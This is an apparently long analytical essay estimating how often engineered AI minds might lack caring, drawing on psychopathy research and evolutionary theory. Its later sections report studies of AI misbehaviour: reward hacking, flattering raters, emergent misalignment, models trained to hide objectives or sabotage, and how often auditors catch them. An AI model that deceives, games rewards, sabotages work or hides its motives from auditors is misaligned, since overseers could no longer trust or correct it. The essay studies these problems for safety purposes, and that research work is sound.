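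*Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (2021), by Pullman, Refaie and colleagues, looked for signs of early damage instead. Problems before or around birth can disturb the developing brain, and people who have had them are somewhat less likely to be right-handed, as are people with schizophrenia. Pullman and colleagues pooled 16 comparisons of more and less psychopathic people, totaling 1,818 participants, to see whether the more psychopathic people were also less often right-handed.

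The study found no significant link between psychopathy and handedness in community, offender or psychiatric samples. In the community samples, the standardised difference was 0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.32), where a positive number means that fewer of the psychopathic group were right-handed. Reducing the influence of one large study lowered it to 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.26). The difference for schizophrenia is about 0.24, which lies inside both intervals, so the community results don't rule out that psychopathy is as strongly linked to disturbed development as schizophrenia is. The offender samples just about rule it out, with an interval ending at 0.23, but ordinary offenders also have high rates of mental illness and developmental problems, so they are not a healthy comparison group.

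The results for particular traits are more interesting but less certain. Offenders with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits, including callousness, tended to be right-handed more often than other offenders, while those with more of the impulsive and antisocial traits tended to be right-handed less often. Both results narrowly missed significance, and the one for callousness depended on excluding an outlying study that had reversed it. If they hold up, callous people have had fairly normal brain development, and the damage shows up mainly in impulsive people. That would fit the exploiter and childhood explanations better than the mutation one. But handedness is a crude measure, and a mutation that affected only a social drive might not change it.

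Heritability doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations. Ene and colleagues report that genetic differences account for 40 to 60% of the variation in psychopathic traits. That is too much for upbringing to explain everything, but it is compatible with both exploiters and mutations, since either could keep genetic variation in a population. Heritability also describes why people differ from one another, which doesn't show whether selection favoured the differences.

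Several studies in the same review do suggest that childhood matters. Willoughby and colleagues found that harsh parenting in infancy predicted callous and unemotional traits at age three. Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adoptive families and found that children whose biological mothers reported antisocial behaviour had more of these traits at 27 months, although the mothers had no contact with them. Frequent positive reinforcement from adoptive mothers largely protected the children from this risk.

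None of this shows that callousness is a useful response to a harsh home, because abuse could produce the same correlation simply by damaging the brain. Međedović and colleagues came closer to testing whether callousness is useful. Among male convicts with the emotional traits of psychopathy, those whose parents had abused drugs or alcohol had more children than those whose parents had not. We would expect this if callousness helps people have more children in bad conditions, but the finding comes from a sample of convicts and needs to be replicated. Pullman and colleagues also cite studies in which a bad home predicted misbehaviour in most young people, but not in callous ones, who misbehaved whatever their home was like. These studies looked at conduct rather than the origins of callousness, so they are only indirect evidence against the childhood explanation.

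The newest test is an experiment on whether people gain by exploiting others. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 448 male students and recruited 60 who scored in the top or bottom quarter. These students played 40 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for small amounts of money. In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators got 2.5 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, he got 5 and the other got nothing.

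The high scorers did not defect significantly more often than the low scorers, but they retaliated more, defecting after 78% of their opponents' defections compared with 68%. After adjusting for how both players had moved and who was playing whom, Balbuena and colleagues found that high scorers earned about half a point more per round, but about a point less when they played each other. The groups' raw totals were almost identical, at 73.5 and 74.0 points.

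The exploiter theory depends on how high and low scorers do against the same opponents, so low earnings between two high scorers are not enough to support it. Balbuena and colleagues simulated these matchups using the students' rates of defection. Over 40 rounds against a low scorer, a high scorer earned 81 points and another low scorer earned 80. Against a high scorer, another high scorer earned 75 and a low scorer earned 74. High scorers were therefore one point ahead whatever the mix of the population. In the formula, a is positive and k is zero, so nothing stops the exploiters from taking over.

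The full simulations added a third strategy, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. More successful strategies became more common in the next generation. Tit-for-tat started at 5% of the population and drove out both groups of students in all 50 runs. Balbuena and colleagues then made it less strict, so that it sometimes defected without provocation and sometimes did not retaliate. With this change, the high scorers took over in all 50 runs, so no run of either version ended with a small, stable minority of exploiters.

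Balbuena and colleagues think their results may explain why psychopathy persists, and suggest that everybody adjusts their selfishness to the situation. But a quarter of all students can't be psychopaths in the clinical sense, and real exploiters can move on before anyone retaliates, which nobody could do in a 40-round match. The study does show that a rate near 1% doesn't follow from the fact that exploitation sometimes benefits the exploiter, though it doesn't refute the exploiter theory.

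The evidence that most psychopaths have suffered gross brain damage is weak, and nobody has shown that selection holds their share of the population at any particular level. Both selection and error may well play a part. Krupp and colleagues suggest that a moderate dose of the relevant genes may have helped people, while an extreme dose harmed them. Pullman and colleagues make the same point about adaptations in general, since a bone can be too dense even if dense bones are useful. If so, many of the people who reach the usual cut-off for psychopathy would be errors, because they are the extreme cases, but most people with milder traits would not be.

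### Whether evolution can make errors

Some people object to counting any of the human rate as evolution's error, because evolution has no goal and so can't miss one. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay about comparisons between evolution and AI training, gives a careful version of this objection. Light-coloured moths did well in England until factories blackened the cities. Dark ones then did better, and light ones recovered when the air cleared. The essay argues that it is misleading to say selection was maximising fitness all along, because fitness only measures how strongly conditions favoured a trait, and the favoured trait kept changing.

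The essay also points out that selection can make a population worse off. A bush that grows a trunk outcompetes its neighbours by shading them, but once every plant has a trunk, they shade each other and all produce less fruit. Psychopathy could be like this if the exploiter theory is right, since the exploiters' genes would persist even though nearly everyone, including most exploiters, would be better off in a population without them.

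Nobody intended people to care, but biologists can talk about function without assuming an intention. Hearts exist because they pumped blood in our ancestors, and a heart that stops pumping has failed in a fairly ordinary sense. Jerome Wakefield's definition of mental disorder, which both Krupp and Pullman use, depends on this idea. Under this definition, a condition is a disorder if it does harm and some mechanism in the person no longer does what selection favoured it for. Psychopathy would count as a disorder if it came from harmful mutations, but not if it were a working strategy.

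Evolution's standard is fitness, but engineers want a different one, and the two sometimes lead to opposite judgements. People seem to recognise their siblings partly by having grown up in the same house, so adopted children come to love brothers and sisters who share none of their recent ancestors. This love is a misfire by Hamilton's rule, but for engineers who want a system to care about people in general, it may be the most encouraging thing about how humans come to care. Conversely, someone who successfully exploits others and has eight children does well by the standard of fitness but would be a disastrous model for an AI system.

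"Error" therefore means a departure from somebody's standard, and the engineers use their own. But it still matters to the engineers whether an uncaring person results from a failure of the usual process or from a different process working as it should.

### How much to subtract

If psychopathy is a strategy that works when exploiters are rare, its rate measures what selection favoured, not how reliably selection produced it. A population could contain exactly 1% exploiters without any errors. Engineers who copied the drives of ordinary people would then have no reason to expect 1% of their designs to lack caring, just as someone who copied a large male sunfish would have no reason to expect a sneaker.

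If the mutation explanation is right, the human rate measures evolution's reliability, and all of it counts as error. One could argue that the rate even understates the error, because selection had been removing faults for thousands of generations before anyone measured it. But the rate also includes faults inherited from earlier generations, which outnumber new ones by nine to one in the illustrative numbers above.

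The childhood explanation is harder to apply to AI. If an adult became callous because their stress system adjusted to a violent home as it evolved to do, that would not count as evolution's error. But engineers who copied the human design without understanding it might copy this mechanism too. A system that met the wrong conditions in training could then become callous through the same mechanism, and for the engineers that would be a failure like any other. They should subtract these cases from the human rate only if they know how to leave the mechanism out or avoid triggering it.

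The evidence doesn't support precise weights for the three explanations. Starting from a human rate of 0.5%, someone who thought about half of psychopaths were real errors would estimate an error rate of 0.25%. Someone who believed the exploiter theory would estimate close to zero, and someone who believed the mutation theory would estimate 0.5%. All of them can treat the human rate as an upper limit on evolution's errors of this kind, because the surveys' count of uncaring people includes those in whom caring failed, provided the surveys recognise them.

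For engineers who only need to avoid a mind that cares about nobody, this correction lowers the expected error rate from roughly 0.3–0.6% of designs to something between that and zero. The direction is fairly certain, since removing people who aren't errors can't increase the count, but the size of the reduction is mostly guesswork. For engineers who need a mind that cares about everyone, the expected error rate stays as high as before, because selection favoured narrow caring and so there is no error to subtract. This is much more certain than anything about psychopaths.

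## Aiming at caring directly instead of at fitness

Selection left most people with a narrow kind of caring. Engineers can aim from the start for a mind that cares about everyone. This looks like their biggest advantage over evolution, but it lowers their error rate only if they can reliably turn that goal into a motive in the machine.

### What a planner can do that selection can't

Natural selection works in small steps, and each step has to help its carriers straight away. This may be why humans still have an appendix. Before surgery, an infected appendix often killed people, so our ancestors might have been better off without one. But small appendices become infected more often than large ones, so people with genes for a slightly smaller appendix do worse, and selection can't get from a large one to none. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021)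 uses this case to explain a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though some larger change would improve it.

Selection is also slow. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

Selection also can't prepare for anything that hasn't happened yet. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why people don't simply want to spread their genes, points out that the brain makes sex pleasant without checking whether it could lead to a child. A human designer might have thought to add a check, but before there were condoms it would have given no reproductive advantage for selection to favour.

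Engineers can start with the goal, work backwards to the changes it requires, and make them all at once, even if any one of them alone would make the system worse. They can add a reward, change the training data, or delete a drive they dislike. They also may not have to tolerate an exploiting minority. If Mealey's theory of sociopathy is right, exploiters would return to the human population after somebody removed them, but no similar process would restore a drive deleted from source code, at least until systems compete for customers.

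### When designers can expect to beat evolution

People who tamper with complicated living things often make them worse. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed a test for drugs and other interventions that are meant to improve healthy people. Anyone who wants to make such a change should first ask why people haven't already evolved that way. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden cost. They describe three kinds of good answer, and someone who wants to build a caring AI system could probably give all of them:

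| Answer | Example in humans | Applied to caring in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tradeoffs: conditions are different now | A craving for sugar and fat was useful when food was scarce | The system has no children to feed, so helping strangers costs it less |
| Value discordance: we want something other than fitness | Contraception | Engineers want concern for strangers, which did little for fitness |
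| Evolutionary restrictions: we have tools that evolution lacked | A titanium skeleton | Engineers can plan, and can change many parts together |

Bostrom and Sandberg consider a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could easily have evolved to produce a similar substance, so more compassion presumably reduced our ancestors' fitness. A very compassionate person would have been less able to threaten savage retaliation, might have spared enemies who later came back, and would have helped people who could never repay it. We might welcome these effects today, so the drug passes the test. This removes one reason to expect the drug to fail, though it could still not work or have an unrelated side effect.

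The same reasoning suggests that a mind could care much more widely than people do, and that we don't see such minds because caring that widely didn't increase fitness. It is weaker evidence about how often a team would succeed in building one. Bostrom and Sandberg compare the person making the change to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a device for collecting rain. The technician starts with a BMW, just as the drug's inventor starts with a working human brain. The designers of a brain-like AGI would have to build a working mind themselves.

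### Which drives Byrnes would keep

Byrnes wants to model AI caring on human social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes four rewards that he thinks account for much of human social life. Two depend on how another person feels in general, and two on how that person feels about you.

| | How the other person feels | How the other person feels about me |
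|---|---|---|
| Friends | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of me |
| Enemies | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes would keep the rewards for friends and leave out the ones for enemies. This would probably pass Bostrom and Sandberg's test, since enjoying a rival's defeat could plausibly have helped our ancestors, and few people want an AI system to enjoy human defeats. Byrnes thinks the hostile rewards are the friendly ones with the sign reversed. If so, a programmer might be able to leave them out fairly cleanly, which would be much harder by breeding people.

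Sympathy Reward isn't enough on its own. Byrnes expects that a powerful system with only Sympathy Reward would ruthlessly maximise pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Such a system would in a sense care about people, since it would be moved by how they feel, but it would still be a catastrophe. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. In people, it leads to pride in being honest and helpful, and to respect for what others want. A very strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm Approval Reward and a very weak one would do nothing, so Byrnes expects some range in between to work, though he doesn't know where it is.

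Installing the two rewards would take three steps:

1. The system needs concepts of human emotions, and the reward code has to be able to find them. Programmers could give the system emotions of its own, or let it learn about people from videos and then search its internals for the right concepts.
2. The system has to use these concepts when it meets people or thinks about them. Detectors for human faces and voices would help, as similar inborn detectors probably do in humans.
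3. The resulting thoughts have to trigger the reward. Watching people on video could be enough for sympathy, but approval would require conversations with people who react to the system. Programmers could choose whose approval counts, which parents of teenagers cannot.

Byrnes admits that nobody has the detailed model of human emotions that would make the first step much easier. The detectors could also be too narrow, leaving the system as indifferent to some people as most of us are to bacteria, or so broad that it spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He leans towards tuning the system to care only about people, and expects animals to benefit because people want them treated well. Even if this design worked perfectly, the system would not care about animals for their own sake, so it would fail by the standards of anyone who wants that.

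He also worries that human decency depends on the chance of getting caught, which would disappear if one side became vastly more powerful. After arguing both sides, he concludes that pride in being honest can survive without that chance, but only in some designs.

### Borrowing what evolution has already made

Some alignment researchers are more optimistic about copying people. They argue that humans are the only general intelligences known to care about anyone, so whatever produces caring in humans must exist and be possible to study. The Wright brothers learned from birds without repeating bird evolution. People also vary widely in how much they care, which suggests that engineers could adjust the mechanism to produce more caring. Picking the most caring person out of a thousand amounts to keeping the more caring half about ten times in a row (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which is little selection compared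 with what engineers can apply.

Sceptics reply that people may treat each other well mainly because they have similar amounts of power, and that our treatment of animals shows what happens when power is unequal. But some people care deeply about animals. We would need to know how their kind of caring works to say whether it would survive in a much more powerful mind.

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI. He argued that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, but said he didn't know how to build such instincts. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun was more sympathetic, and named empathy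 and submission to humans as drives that designers should build in.

A mother's love shows that caring can last despite a huge difference in power. It is also among the narrowest forms of caring, as Hamilton's rule would predict, and many mothers would sacrifice a stranger's child to save their own. Engineers who copied it would have to extend it to several billion unrelated adults, and then stop the AI system from overruling those adults for their own good, as a parent does with a child.

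Language models already borrow from evolution by imitating human writing, which gives their developers a rough working example of caring to start from. But people have also written cruel and dishonest things, so a model that has learned to imitate a considerate person has also learned to imitate a cruel or dishonest one.

### From a goal to a training signal

The learning algorithm receives only a proxy for caring, such as a human rater's score, however clearly the engineers state their goal. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on average, while a flattering one scores 1 if the rater doesn't notice the flattery and 0 if they do. Flattery then scores higher on average if raters notice it less than 30% of the time. In that case, training teaches the system to flatter people who won't notice, even though the engineers wanted honesty.

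Byrnes thinks the problem remains even if the raters make no mistakes. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules, rather than pride in following them. The human Approval Reward works differently because it responds to thoughts. People find it unpleasant to imagine a friend disapproving of something they did, even if the friend will never find out, so they come to dislike the act itself. Nearly all published reward functions score only outward behaviour. On this view, engineers can't install caring by rewarding kind acts more accurately, and need a reward that depends on what the system is thinking. This is why Byrnes's scheme begins by finding concepts inside the system.

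A thought experiment from the debate over comparing evolution with AI tests how much foresight helps. In it, a designer called Ev creates humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She starts with a learning algorithm and adds a reward for eating sugar, a penalty for injury, and many other sensible drives. She then tries out the design on the savannah, fixes what goes wrong, and leaves people alone.

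Today Ev would find people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and refusing to walk under ladders. Some take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Each of her drives made sense in the conditions she had in mind, but people learned to want the things that triggered the rewards, then invented new things that triggered them better. They also thought about their drives and decided they disliked some of them. In the analogy, Ev stands for the AI programmers, a human lifetime for a training run, and the 100,000 years for the time that AI systems spend acting and inventing things without supervision.

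Ev is a better comparison for engineers than blind selection because she knows what she wants and can plan, though she still gets only part of it. One could object that she chose an unusually difficult goal, since no one on the savannah had a concept of genes for a reward to attach to. People do have a concept of kindness, and a system that learned from them probably would too. Ev also walked away, and engineers don't have to. A more basic objection is that analogies with evolution have predicted very little about how neural networks learn, so it would be better to look at the networks.

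### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, on examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with security holes and no warning. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised Nazis and others gave dangerous medical advice, though the new training data contained nothing like this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and it happened in 20% of answers to eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers had picked those eight because the answers were interesting. For 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

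As a control, Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. These models answered the unrelated questions normally. They suggested that the original examples, unlike the changed ones, make sense only if the code's author is malicious. If so, engineers who reward an action may also be training in the motive that would usually explain it, even if nobody mentioned one.

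Less sinister training data can also cause emergent misalignment. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that it emerged from reward hacking in training by reward on programming tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Developers are quite likely to reward cheating by accident, since a loophole in the scoring rule is enough to cause it.

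The effect appears in only some models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 openly available models on secure and insecure code, and had another model score how they completed 240 neutral sentences. GPT-4o became misaligned again. They trained each of the other 12 twice, with different random seeds. Insecure code led to significantly worse scores than secure code both times in two models, once in three, and neither time in seven. The two models that did worse both times each had more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings), and larger models generally did worse (a correlation of 0.67). With so few models, this is only moderate evidence that larger models are more susceptible, but it is a concern for anyone planning to build them.

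All 12 models had been trained on examples that the researchers knew to be bad, so the experiment measures how far a mistake spreads once somebody has made it. The figure of two models out of 12 is therefore not the rate at which engineers make mistakes in their designs. The experiment also doesn't show whether any of the models cared about anyone before that training.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early to avoid misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before they could detect any misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result: they varied the training schedule and found no run that fitted the training examples equally well and left the model better behaved in general. Both results could be right, since a model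 may become good at a task before it reproduces the examples as closely as it eventually will.

Other remedies can hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When they asked for the answers formatted as Python code, 25% were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead.

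Further training on good examples worked better: after 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, even in the code format. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look permitted or requested. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which it reduced misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3%, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it helped considerably against reward hacking. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could later trigger misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. When they later repeated the instruction and asked about other things, 12% to 22% of the answers were misaligned, depending on which model had written the training examples.

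These percentages are rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work showing that they change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Broad effects might also help the engineers, because rewarding a few kinds of considerate behaviour could make a model more considerate in general, though the insecure-code experiments don't test this.

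### What companies are aiming at

The engineers described so far want only to build a caring mind, but most real developers work for companies that also want their systems to be capable and to sell. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that market competition already acts on AI systems like natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, replies that domestication is a better comparison, because people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient and could shape AI systems in a similar way.

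Boudry's comparison is fairer to the engineers, because companies do choose what to reward. But breeders also wanted dogs that could herd sheep or guard a house, and a good guard dog isn't friendly to everyone. An AI company also has to trade caring off against other goals. A system that cared about its users might tell some of them to spend less time with it, and one that cared about everyone might refuse profitable work that hurts people who aren't customers.

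Customers also pay for how a system behaves, so a system that cares and one that only pretends to would sell equally well until the second had a reason to stop pretending. This gives companies a strong incentive to produce considerate behaviour and a much weaker one to find out what causes it. Byrnes lists competition among the reasons developers might never add Approval Reward, even if someone worked out how.

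### Why a first attempt could fail far more often than 1%

Let s be the probability that a design includes a working source of concern for others, and let f be the probability that it still turns out uncaring when it does. The engineers' error rate is then

(1 − s) + s × f

The human rate is evidence about f, how often a recipe that usually works goes wrong, but it is almost no evidence about s, the chance that the engineers include a source of concern that works. If f is 0.5%, in line with the strict surveys of psychopathy, and s is 90%, about 10% of the engineers' designs will lack caring. To keep that total down to 1%, s would have to be about 99.5%.

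Byrnes thinks that s starts near zero for brain-like AGI, because nobody yet knows what reward code to write. He plans for a scenario in which a laboratory has already built a powerful brain-like AGI that lies, cheats and covers its tracks with no concern for anybody, and the programmers ask him for a better reward function. If he is right, nearly all first designs would be uncaring, and high-functioning sociopaths would be a better model for them than the other 99% of humanity.

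He could be wrong, and a system that grew up among people might learn to care about them without a special reward, although experience with wolves and chimpanzees raised in people's homes suggests otherwise. If AGI develops from language models instead, s may be well above zero from the start, depending on how much of the consideration these models borrow from people is real and survives later training.

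For a first brain-like AGI, aiming at caring directly therefore doesn't bring the expected error rate down to the human level. The rate is probably far above 1% of designs, and this is fairly certain as long as nobody knows how to write the social drives. For systems based on language models, it is uncertain whether the rate would be above or below the human level. Aiming directly is most likely to lower the error rate when the goal is a mind that cares about everyone, because human evolution produced very few of those and engineers can at least try to build one. This is only a weak expectation until someone shows that rewarding wide caring produces it.

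## Inspecting and testing a system before release

A team's first design for a caring mind may fail far more often than one time in a hundred, but the team doesn't have to release it. Evolution has no similar safeguard, because although many pregnancies end early when the embryo has a serious chromosomal fault, pregnancy includes no test of whether the child will grow up to care about anyone. People without ordinary concern for others are born and grow up, and natural selection acts only afterwards.

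Engineers can read parts of a finished system's internal workings, test it in invented situations, and decline to release it if they don't like what they find. For everyone else, the relevant error rate is then the share of released systems that lack caring, which can be much lower than the share of designs that lack it. How much lower depends on the miss rate, the share of faulty systems that the checks fail to catch.

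### How good the checks have to be

Let p be the share of designs that are faulty and m the miss rate, and suppose for now that every good design passes. Then p × m of all designs are faulty and get through, and 1 − p are good and get through. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a released system is faulty, which are the starting odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by m. So the highest miss rate that the engineers can afford is

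m = target odds ÷ starting odds

Suppose engineers want the share of faulty designs among those that pass their checks to match 1.2%, the pooled rate of psychopathy in the studies that used a clinical checklist. The target odds are 0.012/0.988, or about 0.0121. If 10% of designs start out faulty, the starting odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Dividing the target odds by the starting odds shows that the checks can miss 10.9% of the faulty designs, so they have to catch about 89%. The table also gives the figures for 0.5%, which is closer to the rate in the strict community surveys.

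| Designs that start out faulty | Share the checks must catch to reach 1.2% | Share they must catch to reach 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 97% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.94% |

The last row roughly matches what Byrnes expects for the first brain-like AGIs. Checks could in principle still bring the rate down to the human level, but they would have to be almost perfect. If every design is faulty, checks can only lead the team to release nothing.

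Two mediocre checks can catch as many faulty systems as one very good check if they miss different ones. Suppose 30% of designs start out faulty and each of two checks catches 90% of them. If the checks are independent, only 1% of the faulty designs get past both, and about 0.4% of released systems are faulty. If both checks miss the same designs, about 4% of released systems are faulty, the same as with one check. If the second check catches half of what the first one missed, the figure is about 2%. So a team that already has one good check should probably look for a second that works differently, even if it is less accurate.

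This is harder than it sounds because developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on that model, points out that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they judged. Their agreement may therefore reflect only a shared assumption. The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but it gives a reason to put such checks nearer to 4% than to 0.4% in the example above.

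False alarms make the requirement stricter. If the checks wrongly reject half of the good designs, half as many good systems reach the market, so the odds that a released one is faulty double. If 10% of designs are faulty at the start, the checks then have to catch 94.5% of the faulty ones instead of 89%. A company that keeps rejecting good designs also has a commercial reason to loosen its checks.

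### How many clean trials it takes

The simplest check is to try a system many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails in a fraction q of situations, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. For small q, this falls to 5% when n × q is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

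Showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, or about 470 if one fails. Showing that it fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million without a failure. A developer can run that many short conversations because computers can hold them in parallel, but that many trials would be very expensive if each were a programming task that took several hours.

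The rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. Even varied trials can only cover situations that the testers have thought of or that earlier systems have met. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in December 2026, when it described its methods for measuring alignment. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* quotes the company as wanting to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test".

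More fundamentally, 300 clean trials of one system measure how often that system misbehaves, but the error rate in question is the share of systems that lack caring. A callous accountant could pass 300 trials of honest bookkeeping. To show that at most 1% of designs lack caring, a team would need to examine about 300 separate designs and correctly find caring in every one, and nobody builds that many general intelligences for this purpose.

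Engineers can also use the rule to measure how good their checks are. Researchers deliberately build faulty systems, give them to auditors who don't know which ones are faulty, and count how many the auditors catch. In the example where 30% of designs start out faulty, the engineers need a miss rate below 2.8%. To show this, they would have to catch somewhat more than 100 planted faults in a row. If half of designs start out faulty, they would need to catch nearly 250.

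### Reading a system's internal states

Looking inside a system might help show why it behaves well, and engineers can do this much more thoroughly than anyone who studies people. A language model processes text in small pieces, roughly words. For each piece, every layer of the network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Whoever runs the model can record all of these activations, whereas no neuroscientist can record every neuron in a living person.

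The hard part is working out what the numbers mean, and researchers have several tools for this:

- A probe is a simple formula that adds up the activations with different weights. Researchers record activations from honest and dishonest statements, for example, and choose the weights so that dishonest ones get high scores. They can then score new statements.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts in which it is active.
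- Steering means adding a pattern to the activations and seeing how the output changes. This helps show whether the pattern influences behaviour or merely accompanies it.
- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words.

Developers have begun to use these tools on systems they plan to release. Anthropic used activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, though it still called this an experiment in its report on the model.

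None of these tools detects caring yet. A probe for dishonesty is possible because researchers know which of their example statements are false. A probe for caring would need examples from a system known to care and from one known not to, and no one has confirmed that any AI system cares. Researchers could use examples of kind and unkind behaviour instead, but the resulting probe might respond equally well to a good imitation of caring.

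Detecting a missing motive is also harder than detecting an extra one. A secret goal has to be represented somewhere in the network, so there is something to find. A system that lacks concern for people might still understand human suffering in detail, just as a psychopath may recognise fear in a face, and differ from a caring system only in what that understanding leads it to do. Steering might eventually help, since it can show what an internal pattern does.

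### What auditors have caught and missed

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a motive deliberately hidden in a language model. They trained the model to pursue an objective, exploiting errors in the scoring of its answers, and not to reveal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. This is encouraging, but a test of one model with one planted fault gives very little idea of how often auditors would miss a hidden motive.

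People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly. In its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Success depended heavily on interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, and on a search of the training data. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten faults that researchers had planted in other models. A person still had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

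Developers' second advantage over evolution and most outside auditors is a complete copy of the training data, which they can search for anything that might have taught the system a bad motive. Psychologists have no complete record of a callous adult's childhood.

In AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty versions of an openly available language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached to it or favouring one country's interests, and was further trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the fault each time. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

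With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts and collect the answers, raised this to 58% without looking at activations. Tools that read internal states raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on models with the strongest training against confessing. The average success rate over all the tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

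This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability was key. But the two studies used different faulty models, and none of the AuditBench tools searched the training data. The agents also often failed to use good evidence. For example, a sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming tasks, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a more capable one might get further with the same tools.

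If a developer's checks caught 58% of faulty systems, an initial fault rate of 10% would fall to about 4.5%, and one of 30% to about 15%. That is an improvement, but still far from the human level. The comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, because a developer only has to notice that something is wrong with a system to withhold it, while the AuditBench agent had to identify the fault. But every AuditBench model was faulty, so the test could not measure how often the agent would have raised a false alarm.

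Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test closer to the actual decision. They trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who normally does this job had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

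The agent's own reports flagged only one of the three. It had noticed incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. Automated checks and careful human ones can therefore have very different miss rates. The score of five out of five is also less impressive than it sounds. A check that missed 63% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty, so three catches can't rule out a high miss rate. Treutlein and colleagues also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

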